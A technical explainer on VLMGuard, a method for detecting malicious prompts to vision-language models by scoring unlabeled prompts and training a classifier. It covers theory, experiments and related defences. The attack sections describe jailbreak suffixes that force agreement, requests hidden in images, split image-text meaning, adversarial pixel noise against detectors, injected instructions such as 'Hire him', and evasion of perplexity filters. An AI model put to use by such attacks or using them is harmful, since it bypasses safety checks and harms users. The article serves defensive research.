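# VLMGuard: detecting malicious prompts to vision-language models from unlabeled user prompts

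## Malicious prompts to vision-language models and the ways to detect them

VLMGuard is a method for training a detector of malicious prompts to vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text together and answer in text. Many detectors learn from prompts that people have labeled malicious or benign. VLMGuard starts with a mix of unlabeled user prompts, gives each one a provisional label based on numbers the VLM computes internally, and trains a small classifier on those labels. Du, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) published the first version, *VLMGuard*, in October 2024. Xuefeng (Sean) Du and Yixuan (Sharon) Li were at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the other six authors were at Microsoft. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) revised it heavily for the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, in a paper also titled *VLMGuard*. Its first author, Junlin Fang, and corresponding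 author, Du, were both at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The revision changed most of the models and all the datasets, and added a theoretical argument and more robustness tests. The 2026 paper is the current account of the method, but the 2024 paper still matters for instructions hidden in images using noise, which the main tests in the 2026 paper leave out.

Three other projects have names similar to VLMGuard. *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters a VLM's internal representations while it runs, so that it refuses harmful requests more often. *VLMGuard-R1* (Chen, Pang and colleagues, 2025) places a second model in front of the VLM to rewrite the text of risky prompts. VLGuard, without the M, is a dataset for teaching VLMs to refuse, introduced in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024). Fang's team later used it to test VLMGuard.

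### What a second input channel changes

A typical VLM has three parts. A visual encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projection layer converts these into the same form as the vectors for text tokens (words or pieces of words), and a language model processes both as one sequence. At every layer, the language model computes a vector for each token, usually of several thousand numbers. This vector is called a representation, embedding, activation or hidden state. Detectors often use the last token's representation because each representation can depend only on its own token and those before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt, including the picture. The model uses the last token's representation at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible first token of its answer.

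Turning a language model into a VLM weakens its safety training even before anyone attacks it. Zong and colleagues put 200 unsafe questions, without images, to the language model Vicuna-7B and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM built on it. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of them and LLaVA 26.5%. Removing the harmful samples they had found in LLaVA's training data lowered its figure only to 22.5%. LLaVA also answered more of the safe questions that merely sound dangerous (91% against 74%), so part of the change is that it refuses less in general. Attaching an irrelevant image weakens safety further. In the VLM-Guard paper, Liu and colleagues found that harmful instructions succeeded against LLaVA 15% of the time as plain text and 34% of the time with a blank image attached. They attribute this to a gap between image and text representations, which blurs a distinction between harmful and harmless requests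 that is clear in the language model alone.

An attacker can then use the image in several ways. One is to write the forbidden request in the image, where a filter that checks only the text prompt will miss it. Another is to split the meaning between the text and the image. Chen's team gives the example of "I want to embrace the new world", a sentence that is harmless on its own, paired with a photograph looking down from a rooftop.

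Images are also easier than text to attack with an automated search, because each pixel can shift by a tiny amount while text changes only by whole tokens. An attacker who has the model's parameters can therefore follow the gradient, the direction of change that most raises the chance of the desired output. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) tried this on their own detector. Changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 raised the share of harmful prompts it passed as safe from 21% to 70%. On a separate set of text-only prompts, a search over text suffixes had a similar effect, raising the share from 4% to 72%. Images seem to make the search easier more than they increase what a determined attacker can finally achieve.

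### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants output that safety training should make the model refuse. Suppose a VLM has been trained not to identify strangers in photographs. A user uploads a street scene, asks who the woman on the left is, and adds that the reply must open with "Absolutely, here's". This instruction pushes the model to start its reply as if it had already agreed. Zong's team used a similar suffix in their tests.

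The user is usually the victim of an injected instruction, which someone else has planted in material that the model processes for the user. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that screens job applications, in which an instruction inserted into the input makes the program answer "Hire him" whatever the résumé contains. Images can carry such instructions as noise that a person would hardly notice. In tests by Du and colleagues, altered images made the VLM reply in a different language, slant its answer politically, or append spam.

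The difference matters for detection because "Hire him" breaks no content policy. A detector that checks the prompt or the answer for violence or fraud would not flag it.

The datasets also count prompts outside these two types as malicious. Fang and colleagues define a malicious prompt by its intent to induce unsafe behavior, but their experiments use each dataset's existing labels. These cover jailbreaks, plain requests for restricted advice (such as on medical treatment), and requests that are unsafe only in the situation the picture shows. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between malicious and benign prompts depends on context. A detector trained and tested this way learns the labeling conventions of particular datasets along with anything more general, which matters when interpreting the results.

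### How existing detectors work

The most direct approach is to have a model judge the prompt. In self-detection, the protected VLM does this itself: it receives the user's image and text with a note that the request may contain an attack, and must return the probability of a harmful answer as a number between 0 and 1. This method needs no training data, but it relies on the judgment of the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

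Other models are trained specifically to detect harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision takes a list of 13 hazard categories and a conversation with an image, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories violated. To teach it to judge prompts, Chi and colleagues trained it on 22,500 prompt-image pairs labeled by people or by a larger model. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) checks an image against a written policy and returns a rating, a category and a reason. An operator can edit the policy, for instance to allow images of cannabis where it is legal. Because LlavaGuard rates the image, it isn't designed to catch a harmful question attached to a harmless photograph. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) train a model to write out its reasoning before labeling the prompt and the VLM's answer as harmful or unharmful. They trained it first on 123,000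 samples with reasoning written by GPT-4o, then with reinforcement learning.

JailGuard tests how fragile a prompt is, regardless of its topic. It makes several altered copies of the prompt, by changing words or turning the picture gray, then runs each through the VLM and measures how much the answers differ. A carefully tuned attack tends to fail under small changes, while an ordinary question gets much the same answer each time. The method requires no model training, but it does require several runs per prompt and a threshold set on known attacks. It also covers injected instructions, since it does not depend on the answer being harmful.

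Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, write it as

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(token i | the tokens before it) ).

If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4; at one in a thousand, it would be 1,000. A perplexity filter blocks prompts above some threshold. This catches the gibberish suffixes that automated searches often produce, but misses jailbreaks written in fluent prose. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) also reports that attackers can almost always get past the simple version of the filter if their search optimizes for low perplexity as well.

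Two further scores, both first developed for text, use gradients. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs the prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. In certain parts of the network, these changes are similar across unsafe prompts, so the score measures how closely a prompt's changes match the pattern from known unsafe prompts. Two safe and two unsafe examples are enough to find the pattern, but the method needs access to the model's parameters. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) samples several answers to the same prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise, it randomly perturbs the prompt's word vectors and estimates how steeply the refusal rate changes, since the change is steeper for jailbreaks. The threshold is set on benign prompts to give a false-alarm rate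 the operator accepts. The estimate requires many runs of the model.

CIDER and MirrorCheck look for tampering in the image. As Du and colleagues describe them, they compare the embedding of the original image with that of a denoised copy, and a large difference suggests that someone added adversarial noise. The denoising requires an extra image model. Both methods should detect little when the attack is in the text prompt or in legible lettering in the image.

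The last family of methods uses the VLM's own representations. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) collects words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "unable", and measures at each layer how strongly the last token's representation points toward them. It uses a few safe and unsafe examples to choose the layers, then adds up the signal over them to get a score, without any training. Jiang, Gao and colleagues also found that the refusal signal peaks later in the network when a jailbreak comes with an image, and that later peaks go with more successful attacks. So the image delays and weakens the signal but doesn't erase it, which is somewhat reassuring for any method that relies on internal representations. ASTRA also uses representations, but according to Fang and colleagues it depends on adversarial images generated in advance against each VLM.

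Like these last two, VLMGuard works from the VLM's representations, but it gets its training signal from unlabeled user prompts.

### Learning from prompts that nobody has labeled

Labeled malicious prompts take a lot of work to produce. The training part of VLGuard has 2,000 images and about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs. Helff and colleagues ended up with 5,466 samples, and generated the written rationales by machine because human annotation was too slow to let the dataset grow. Some prompts are too ambiguous to label. Chi and colleagues give the example of "how do I buy this" beside a picture of several objects, where the right label depends on which object the user means.

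Labeled data is not always scarce, though. Liu's team assembled 123,000 samples for GuardReasoner-VL by merging existing datasets and having GPT-4o write the reasoning. The stronger argument for VLMGuard is that labeled datasets become outdated as attackers invent new methods and developers release new models. Zhang and colleagues, who tuned JailGuard on 15 known attack types, warn that it may fail on unseen ones. A policy change can also make a correct label wrong. A deployed VLM continually receives current prompts, which its operator can keep with users' consent, but the operator has no record of which ones were malicious.

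Both versions of VLMGuard describe such a collection as a mixture:

unlabeled prompts = (1 − π) × benign prompts + π × malicious prompts.

Each term stands for a probability distribution over prompts, and π, the share of malicious prompts, is between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this the Huber contamination model, after Peter Huber, who used it to study estimates from data with a small fraction of bad entries. In the main 2026 experiments, π is 0.005. The largest training collection has 16,103 prompts, of which 80 are malicious, and the smallest has 981, of which 4 are malicious.

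The formula alone assumes very little, since any collection of prompts is some mixture of benign and malicious ones. VLMGuard also assumes that π, the malicious share, is small, so that the average prompt is close to the average benign prompt. It further assumes that malicious prompts lie far enough from that average in the VLM's representations for a score based on distance along a few directions to identify many of them. The method uses 100 labeled prompts, kept separate from the unlabeled collection, to choose its settings, so it is not entirely label-free.

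### Measuring a detector

Most detectors score each prompt and flag those above a threshold chosen by the operator. If four benign prompts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two malicious ones score 0.5 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.4 catches both malicious prompts but also flags one benign prompt. The false-positive rate, the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged, is then 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces this rate to zero but misses the malicious prompt that scored 0.5.

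AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the example, the malicious prompt scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. The exception is the pair with a malicious prompt at 0.5 and a benign one at 0.6. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

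AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it does not depend on π, the fraction of prompts that are malicious, but an operator's workload does. If π is 0.005, then 10,000 prompts include 50 malicious and 9,950 benign ones. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 500 false alarms, or ten for every malicious prompt, even if it caught all 50.

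## Scoring unlabeled prompts from the model's internal representations

VLMGuard's first stage gives each unlabeled prompt a projection score and uses it to assign a provisional label. If malicious prompts are rare and lie far from the average, as VLMGuard assumes, a few of them can account for much of the variation in the collection. Malicious prompts may then stand out along the directions of greatest variation.

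### Computing the score

VLMGuard runs each of the N prompts through the VLM and keeps the last token's representation at one layer. For prompt i, this is a vector f_i of d numbers. VLMGuard then subtracts the average of the N vectors, μ, from each one, so that each vector describes how its prompt differs from the average.

Next they stack these differences as the rows of a matrix F_c and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the matrix as

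F_c = U S Vᵀ.

The columns of V are directions v_1, v_2, …, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The prompts spread out most along v_1. Among the directions at right angles to v_1, they spread out most along v_2, and so on. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …, which measure this spread. Each λ_j² is the sum, over all prompts, of the squared distance from the average, measured along v_j. The score does not use U.

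The projection score of prompt i is

κ_i = (1/k) × Σ_j λ_j × ⟨f_i − μ, v_j⟩², with j running from 1 to k.

Here k is the number of directions kept. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which gives the prompt's signed distance from the average along v_j. Squaring removes the sign, and multiplying by λ_j gives more weight to directions with more spread. Prompts with κ_i above a threshold T are labeled "malicious" and the rest "benign". The score measures how unusual a prompt is along the collection's main directions of variation, not how harmful it is.

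VLMGuard uses the 100 labeled prompts to choose the layer, k and T. It picks the layer and k that give the projection score the highest AUROC on those prompts, and the T with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of malicious prompts caught and the share of benign prompts passed. Both measures require some malicious examples. If an operator labeled 100 prompts at random from traffic with a malicious share (π) of 0.005, they would have a 61% chance of finding no malicious prompts. The operator would therefore need to search for attacks deliberately or take them from a public dataset.

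### A worked example, and how it fails

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, x and y, and the collection has ten prompts. Nine are benign and lie at x = 0, with three each at y = 1, y = 0 and y = −1. The tenth is malicious and lies at (10, 0).

The average is (1, 0). Subtracting it puts the nine benign prompts at x = −1 and the malicious one at x = 9. The squared distances along x add up to 9 × 1 + 81 = 90, and those along y add up to 6, so the top direction is x. With k = 1, and leaving out the constant λ_1, each benign prompt scores 1 and the malicious prompt scores 81. Any threshold between these values labels all ten correctly.

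If the six outer benign prompts move to y = 4 and y = −4 and the malicious prompt stays where it is, the squared distances along y add up to 96. That is more than 90, so the top direction becomes y. The six outer benign prompts now score 16, while the malicious prompt scores 0, the same as the three benign prompts in the middle. A threshold of 10 would label the six outer benign prompts malicious and the malicious prompt benign.

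The method's main weakness is that SVD finds whatever varies most, which in a collection of user prompts could be phrasing, instruction style or length rather than malicious intent. Fang and colleagues showed this by translating benign prompts into another language and back, which changes the wording but preserves the intent. The paraphrases got systematically higher projection scores than the originals, and their scores overlapped much more with those of the malicious prompts. The second-stage prompt classifier is largely there to correct such errors.

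Keeping more directions also helps. In the second example, with k = 2 and again without the weights, the malicious prompt scores 40.5, the outer benign prompts 8.5 and the middle ones 0.5. The malicious prompt now stands out because the score includes the second direction, which captures the class difference. But each extra direction also brings in more of the ordinary variation among benign prompts, so too large a k can make detection worse.

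### When theory predicts a separation

The 2024 version of VLMGuard had no theorem to justify the score. It argued that whether a prompt is malicious should be among the main sources of variation in the collection, and supported this with a plot in which malicious and benign prompts had reasonably separate scores. The 2026 version adds a proof in an appendix.

The proof starts by splitting the variance of the collection in two. One part is the variation within each class. The other comes from the difference between the classes, lies entirely along the line joining their means, and equals

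π(1 − π)Δ²,

where Δ is the distance between the mean benign and mean malicious representations. In the example, π is 0.1 and Δ is 10, so this part is 9. The within-class variance along y is 0.6 in the first arrangement and 9.6 in the second, which is why the top direction switches.

Fang and colleagues prove that the top direction lies within 45 degrees of the class difference whenever π(1 − π)Δ² ≥ 2σ², where σ is the largest standard deviation of either class in any direction. When malicious prompts are rare, meeting this condition requires a large Δ. At π = 0.1, Δ must be at least about 4.7σ. At π = 0.005, the value in the main experiments, it must be at least about 20σ, and two classes that far apart would barely overlap. The top direction may still align at smaller distances, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

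Fang and colleagues therefore use several directions. They define α_k as the share of the class difference that the top k directions capture. It is 1 if the line between the two class means lies entirely within those directions, and 0 if it is perpendicular to all of them. They measure α_k on representations from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of their test models, across three pairings of datasets. At π = 0.005, three directions capture 56–65% of the difference, five capture 67–75%, and ten capture 80–89%. Ten random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would capture well under 1%, so the main directions of variation clearly carry information about the class. But a good part of the difference lies outside the top three. Computing α_k requires knowing which prompts are malicious, so an operator could not check it on an unlabeled collection.

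The main theorem gives a lower bound on the gap between the average malicious score and the average benign score:

average gap ≥ (1 − 2π)α_kΔ² − 2kσ².

The first term comes from the positions of the two means. The malicious mean is (1 − π)Δ from the overall average, and the benign mean is πΔ from it. The squares of these distances differ by (1 − 2π)Δ², and the top k directions capture a fraction α_k of that difference. The second term is included because benign prompts may vary more than malicious ones along those directions, which would raise the benign prompts' scores.

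With ten directions, α_k = 0.8 and π = 0.005, the bound is positive once Δ exceeds about 5σ, which is much easier to satisfy than 20σ. With three directions and α_k = 0.56, about 3.3σ is enough, because the penalty 2kσ² grows faster with k than the captured share does. Fang and colleagues report α_k but not Δ or σ, so the bound could be negative for their data, which would make it uninformative.

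The theorem also differs from the method in that it analyzes a score without the weights λ_j, which VLMGuard uses. It compares average scores, which don't show how many prompts fall on the wrong side of T. One extreme malicious prompt could raise the average while the others went undetected. The theorem also assumes that the mean and directions are those of the whole population of prompts. The smallest training collection probably has fewer prompts than the representations have dimensions, so the estimated directions could be quite noisy. The paper omits the standard argument for extending the result to finite samples.

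Finally, the first term turns negative once π exceeds one half, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a collection that is mostly malicious. The main text informally gives the gap as roughly (1 − π)Δ² minus a constant, which can be positive even when π exceeds one half. The two expressions agree, up to a constant factor, only when malicious prompts are rare. The theorem therefore does not explain why the full method still performed well in tests with a malicious majority.

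### How accurate the provisional labels are

Fang and colleagues checked the provisional labels more directly by comparing them with the true ones for 1,281 prompts drawn from VLGuard and MSSBench, a benchmark of requests whose safety depends on the situation shown in the image. Six of the prompts were malicious (π = 0.005). The projection score labeled 20 prompts malicious, including five of those six.

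Of the 20 prompts labeled malicious, five actually are, whereas 20 prompts picked at random would include a malicious one only about one time in eleven. The other 15, three quarters of the "malicious" training examples, are benign. The "benign" group is nearly pure, with one malicious prompt among 1,261. The paper also reports that 98.75% of the labels are correct, but this figure is not very informative because attacks are so rare that labeling every prompt benign would score 99.5%.

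As attacks become more common, a larger share of the prompts labeled malicious are actually malicious. At π = 0.1, the score found 135 of 142 malicious prompts and wrongly labeled 78 benign ones as malicious, so nearly two thirds of its malicious labels were correct. All these figures come from one model and one pair of datasets, and they depend on a threshold set with labeled examples from the same benchmarks. At the lowest π, there were only six malicious prompts, so one more miss would cut the proportion found from 83% to 67%.

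### Choosing the layer, the token and the directions

Both versions of the paper vary the first-stage settings one at a time and mostly measure the effect on the finished detector's AUROC, not on the accuracy of the provisional labels. The second-stage prompt classifier takes the same representation as its input, so a better choice of layer or token may be helping that stage as well as the first.

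In tests on VLGuard and MSSBench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reading the representation at the last token gave the highest AUROC, 92.0%. Averaging over all tokens gave 87.5%. Using the text token two thirds of the way through the prompt gave 85.1%, and using the one a third of the way through gave 82.9%.

The best layer for detection differed between the 2024 and 2026 versions of the paper. In the 2024 tests on LLaVA, later layers generally did better, and the paper's plot of projection scores uses layer 31. In the 2026 tests on Qwen, detection improved up to the intermediate layers and then declined, and the corresponding plot uses layer 8. The 2024 version suggests that the last layers condense the relevant information, while the 2026 version suggests that they specialize in generating text. Both explanations are plausible, but they conflict, and the tests do not show which is right because the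 model and the attacks both changed between versions. An operator therefore has to choose the layer again for each model, using labeled examples.

The same is true of the point within a layer. A transformer layer first runs an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and then processes the result further. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the 2024 version got its best results from the layer's final output. The 2026 version, using the same model on different data, did 3 to 5 points better with the output of the attention step. Fang and colleagues say they chose the layer, k and T on the 100 labeled prompts, but they don't list this setting among them. The comparison they cite for this choice contains the same figures as their main results, so the reported performance on LLaVA may be somewhat optimistic.

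The 2026 version tested k, the number of directions, from 1 to 15, and the 2024 version tested it from 1 to 10. A moderate k worked best in both, which fits the trade-off in the theory. The weights λ_j also help, since removing them lowered AUROC by 2.3 to 3.9 points on Qwen in the 2026 tests and by 1 to 2.4 points in the 2024 tests. This is a little surprising, because weighting makes the score rely even more on the top direction, where the paraphrasing problem should be worst. Evidently that direction was useful enough in these datasets to justify the weighting.

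Adding up the scores from all layers worked worse than using the best single layer. The drop was 4.6 to 10.5 points in 2026, and in 2024 AUROC fell from above 90% to between 68% and 75%. This is probably because many layers separate the classes poorly and add mostly noise.

### Where the score comes from

The projection score predates VLMGuard. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAL ("Separate And Learn"), a method for detecting images that belong to none of the categories an image classifier was trained to recognize. Like VLMGuard, SAL first scores a mixed, unlabeled collection using SVD, then trains a detector on the apparent outliers.

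SAL's vectors, however, are gradients, which describe how the classifier's parameters would have to change to fit each image better. SAL subtracts the average gradient of a separate set of labeled, normal images from each unlabeled image's gradient, then scores the image by the squared projection of the difference onto the single top direction. The normal images provide a clean reference point and let the user set the threshold without labeled outliers, for example so that 95% of normal images fall below it. The SAL paper also proves bounds on the share of normal images wrongly flagged and the share of outliers missed, which is a stronger kind of result than VLMGuard's bound on average scores.

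*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) adapted the approach to language models to detect false statements in generated answers. It replaced gradients with the last token's representation, used k weighted directions instead of one, and dropped the clean reference set. It computed the average from the unlabeled mixture and set aside 100 labeled examples for validation, which it used to choose settings, including the threshold. The resulting formula is the same as VLMGuard's except for notation.

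VLMGuard's first stage is therefore the same as HaloScope's, but applied to image-and-text prompts instead of generated answers. The 2026 paper mainly adds the theory and the measurements of label quality. Both versions of VLMGuard cite HaloScope and describe it as different in its problem or design, but neither mentions that the score is identical. Du's doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), makes the connection clearer by presenting hallucination detection and malicious prompt detection in one figure.

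*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) used the same underlying idea even earlier, to protect a model from corrupted training data. Its algorithm trains the model, computes a gradient for each example, and subtracts the average gradient. It scores each example by squaring the projection of the resulting gradient onto the top singular direction. It then removes some of the highest-scoring examples and repeats until the remaining variation is small enough. On a spam dataset with 1% of the data corrupted, this gave a test error of about 7%, compared with at least 13% for the other defenses tested and 3% with no corruption.

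*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) did the same with representations to find poisoned training images, which teach a network to misclassify any picture containing a planted mark. Its score is the same as VLMGuard's with k = 1 and no weight. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to poisoned training data for models of computer code.

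The later papers credit this earlier work unevenly. The SAL paper shares an author, Ilias Diakonikolas, with Sever, which it cites, noting that Sever used a gradient-based score to remove outliers. But it describes its own score as new and does not cite Tran and colleagues. HaloScope cites SAL only in passing, among papers on out-of-distribution detection. Neither version of VLMGuard cites Sever or the work on poisoned images.

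The omission matters because the comparison with poisoned images shows how much harder VLMGuard's problem is. Tran and colleagues also proved a separation theorem. It concludes that some threshold misplaces only a tiny share of either group, which is a stronger conclusion than VLMGuard's. Their theorem requires Δ² to be at least 6σ² divided by the poisoned share, so Δ must be at least about 11σ at the 5% share typical of their experiments, and about 35σ at 0.5%.

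They also had two advantages that VLMGuard lacks. They ran SVD separately on the images under each label, which removes much of the ordinary variation, whereas VLMGuard pools prompts of every topic and style. Their network had also trained on the poisoned images, which encouraged it to amplify the planted mark in its representations. VLMGuard does not change the VLM, so it relies on whatever separation between benign and malicious prompts already exists in the model's representations.

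## Training the classifier on noisy labels

VLMGuard's second stage trains the prompt classifier, a small neural network, to tell the two provisionally labeled groups apart. The operator then uses this network on new prompts in place of the projection score. In the VLGuard and MSSBench collection, 15 of the 20 prompts labeled malicious were benign, so the network has to be more accurate than the labels it learns from.

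### The network and its loss

The classifier reads the same representation as the projection score. Fang and colleagues use a three-layer network with an intermediate width of 1,024 and train it for 20 passes over the data. For each prompt the network returns one number, h, and training minimizes

(average of log(1 + exp(−h)) over the "malicious" group) + (average of log(1 + exp(h)) over the "benign" group).

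Like the usual logistic loss, this loss pushes h up for one group and down for the other, but it averages each group separately, so each of the 20 "malicious" prompts counts about 63 times as much as each of the 1,261 "benign" ones. With a single average over all prompts, the network could reach a low loss by classifying nearly everything as benign. The drawback is that the 15 mislabeled prompts make up three quarters of the malicious group's weight.

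For a new prompt, VLMGuard converts h into a score between 0 and 1, S = 1/(1 + exp(−h)), and flags the prompt if S is at least τ. This threshold is separate from T, which only divides the training prompts. Because both groups have equal weight, a score of 0.5 from a well-fitted network means that the representation is equally typical of the two groups, even though one is far larger. S is therefore not the probability that a prompt is malicious, and an operator would have to set τ by looking at scores on real traffic.

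### How a classifier can outdo its labels

Suppose the 15 errors were benign prompts picked at random. The "malicious" group would then be a quarter real attacks and three quarters ordinary prompts, and the "benign" group would be almost pure. Anything more common among attacks would still be more common in the "malicious" group, but the difference would be smaller. A perfectly fitted network would give S = 0.43 to a representation that never occurs among attacks, 0.76 to one that is ten times as common among attacks as among benign prompts, and 0.96 to one that is a hundred times as common. These scores are distorted but in the right order, and AUROC depends only on the order.

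Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this in general. Let α be the share of benign prompts in the "malicious" group and β the share of malicious prompts in the "benign" group. Then for any detector

AUROC on the noisy labels = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2.

Here α is 0.75 and β is about 0.001, so a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 62% against the noisy labels, and guessing would still have 50%. Any gain in true AUROC raises the noisy AUROC by about a quarter as much, so the detector that ranks best on the noisy labels also ranks best on the true ones. Random label errors do increase the amount of data needed for learning, which is a concern when the "malicious" group has 20 members.

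VLMGuard's errors are not random, though, because each label depends only on whether the projection score κ exceeds T. Since κ is computed from the same representation that the network takes as input, a flexible enough network, trained for long enough, could reproduce the labels exactly, including the mistakes. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extends the theory to errors that depend on the input, but assumes that the error rates for true positives and true negatives add up to less than 1 at every input. For VLMGuard they add up to exactly 1 everywhere, because above T the score mislabels every benign prompt and no malicious one, and below T the reverse. The 2016 paper notes that in this case the label carries no information about the truth at that input. These theorems therefore give no reason to expect the classifier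 to outperform κ, and any advantage has to come from the network not fitting its labels perfectly.

The ten-prompt example from the first stage shows how that could work. In its second arrangement, the malicious prompt lies at (10, 0), six benign prompts lie at y = 4 or y = −4, and three lie at the origin. With k = 2, no weights and a threshold of 5, the projection score κ labels the malicious prompt and all six outer benign prompts "malicious", so six of the seven "malicious" labels are wrong. The best linear rule fitted to these labels still ignores y and relies on x alone, because the outer prompts lie on opposite sides and cancel out. Given a new benign prompt at (0, 8) and a new malicious one at (6, 0), κ ranks the benign prompt higher (32.5 against 12.5), while the linear rule ranks them correctly.

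The cancellation requires outer prompts on both sides. It also fails if the network is flexible enough to learn "far from the middle in either direction", which VLMGuard's network probably is. Short training may prevent the network from learning this, since 20 passes over 1,281 prompts in batches of 128 come to only about 220 updates. This mechanism is a guess. Fang's team instead attributes the result to the network's access to the whole representation, where κ uses only a few directions. The experiments do not separate the two explanations.

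### Tests against the projection score

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the classifier with κ itself as the detector. In 2026, Fang and colleagues found that the classifier had a higher AUROC than κ on all three pairings of datasets with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Du and colleagues had found the same in 2024 on four datasets with LLaVA. The 2026 tests used the layer and k that gave κ its best AUROC on the labeled prompts, so the settings, if anything, favored κ.

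The back-translation test supports the same conclusion. The classifier clearly separated the reworded benign prompts from the malicious ones, which the projection score had not done. The paper shows this in plots of the scores but doesn't give the number of extra false alarms, which an operator would want to know.

Another test used benign prompts with unusual content. VLMGuard added 200 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems with images, to the training mixture and another 200 to the test set. Measured by maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two sets of vectors, the MMMU questions were further from the ordinary benign prompts (0.97) than the malicious prompts were (0.74). The classifier still gave most of the MMMU questions low scores.

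This result is better than the theory would suggest. The MMMU questions outnumbered the malicious prompts in the training mixture by more than 30 to 1 and lay further from the center, so they should have dominated the main directions of variation and received high projection scores. The paper does not report how many of them the first stage labeled malicious, so it's unclear whether the classifier corrected wrong labels or the first stage had labeled the questions correctly. The test is also weak evidence of how the classifier handles unfamiliar benign prompts, because it had trained on 200 questions from the same source.

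### How the mixture affects the result

Fang and colleagues varied the malicious share on VLGuard and MSSBench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Malicious share (π) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (%) | 88.16 | 91.95 | 96.71 | 94.08 | 94.87 | 96.51 | 95.78 |

At π = 0.001 the mixture contains a single malicious prompt. The test set has 515, covering many kinds of request. One example can hardly have taught the network to recognize them, so much of the performance must come from something else. Perhaps unusual benign prompts happen to resemble malicious ones at the chosen layer, and selection using the labeled prompts favored that layer for this reason. A run with no malicious prompts in the mixture would show how much they contribute, but the paper doesn't include one.

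It is also puzzling that AUROC stays near 96% above π = 0.5, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The average prompt is then closer to the malicious ones, so the benign prompts should be the outliers and the provisional labels could come out reversed. Malicious prompts may be more varied than benign ones at some layers, which would keep their projection scores higher, and the layer chosen using the labeled prompts may be one of these. The paper also says that these runs keep the benign prompts unchanged and vary only the number of malicious ones. But with 1,275 benign prompts, π = 0.9 would require 11,475 malicious prompts, and the training set has only 1,326. The runs at 0.7 and 0.9 must have used fewer benign prompts or repeated malicious ones.

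In a separate experiment, Fang's team held the malicious prompts fixed and changed the number of benign ones. AUROC was 97.81% with 100 benign prompts, 96.18% with 400, 92.77% with 800 and 91.95% with the full 1,275. In the 2024 version, Du and colleagues saw a steeper fall, from 98.71% with 100 benign prompts to 88.24% with 792. Adding benign prompts dilutes the malicious ones. Their proportion seems to matter more than their number, since six malicious prompts among about a hundred benign ones gave slightly better results than 142 among 1,275.

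Both versions therefore suggest that operators periodically filter benign prompts out of the collection, which requires a way to tell which prompts are benign. An operator could discard the prompts that an earlier detector scored lowest, but this risks discarding the attacks that the detector misses. Neither version tests a filtering procedure.

### How many labels the method needs

The VLMGuard paper describes the method as requiring no extra human annotation, and in one comparison as requiring no labeled data, but the method uses 100 labeled prompts to choose the layer, k and T. The paper says these amount to about 0.6% of the unlabeled collection, which is the figure for the largest collection; for the smallest, it is about 10%. If at least a tenth of the labeled prompts are malicious, the operator has at least 10 known attacks, more than the 4 or 6 in either of the two smaller unlabeled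 mixtures.

Of the three settings, T matters least. AUROC stayed above 90% whenever T marked 40% or fewer of the prompts as malicious. In the main mixture of 1,281 prompts, 40% would be about 512, of which at most six could be real attacks. The labeled prompts are probably most useful for choosing the layer, since performance varies considerably between layers.

An alternative is to train a classifier on the 100 labeled prompts and ignore the unlabeled ones. Research on text classification suggests that this could be a strong competitor. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examined methods that learn from noisy labels on eight English datasets. Without correct labels for choosing settings, the methods barely improved on the noisy labels themselves. They did better with correct labels for choosing settings, but on most of the classification tasks, training directly on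 those correct labels worked better still once there were 10 to 20 per category.

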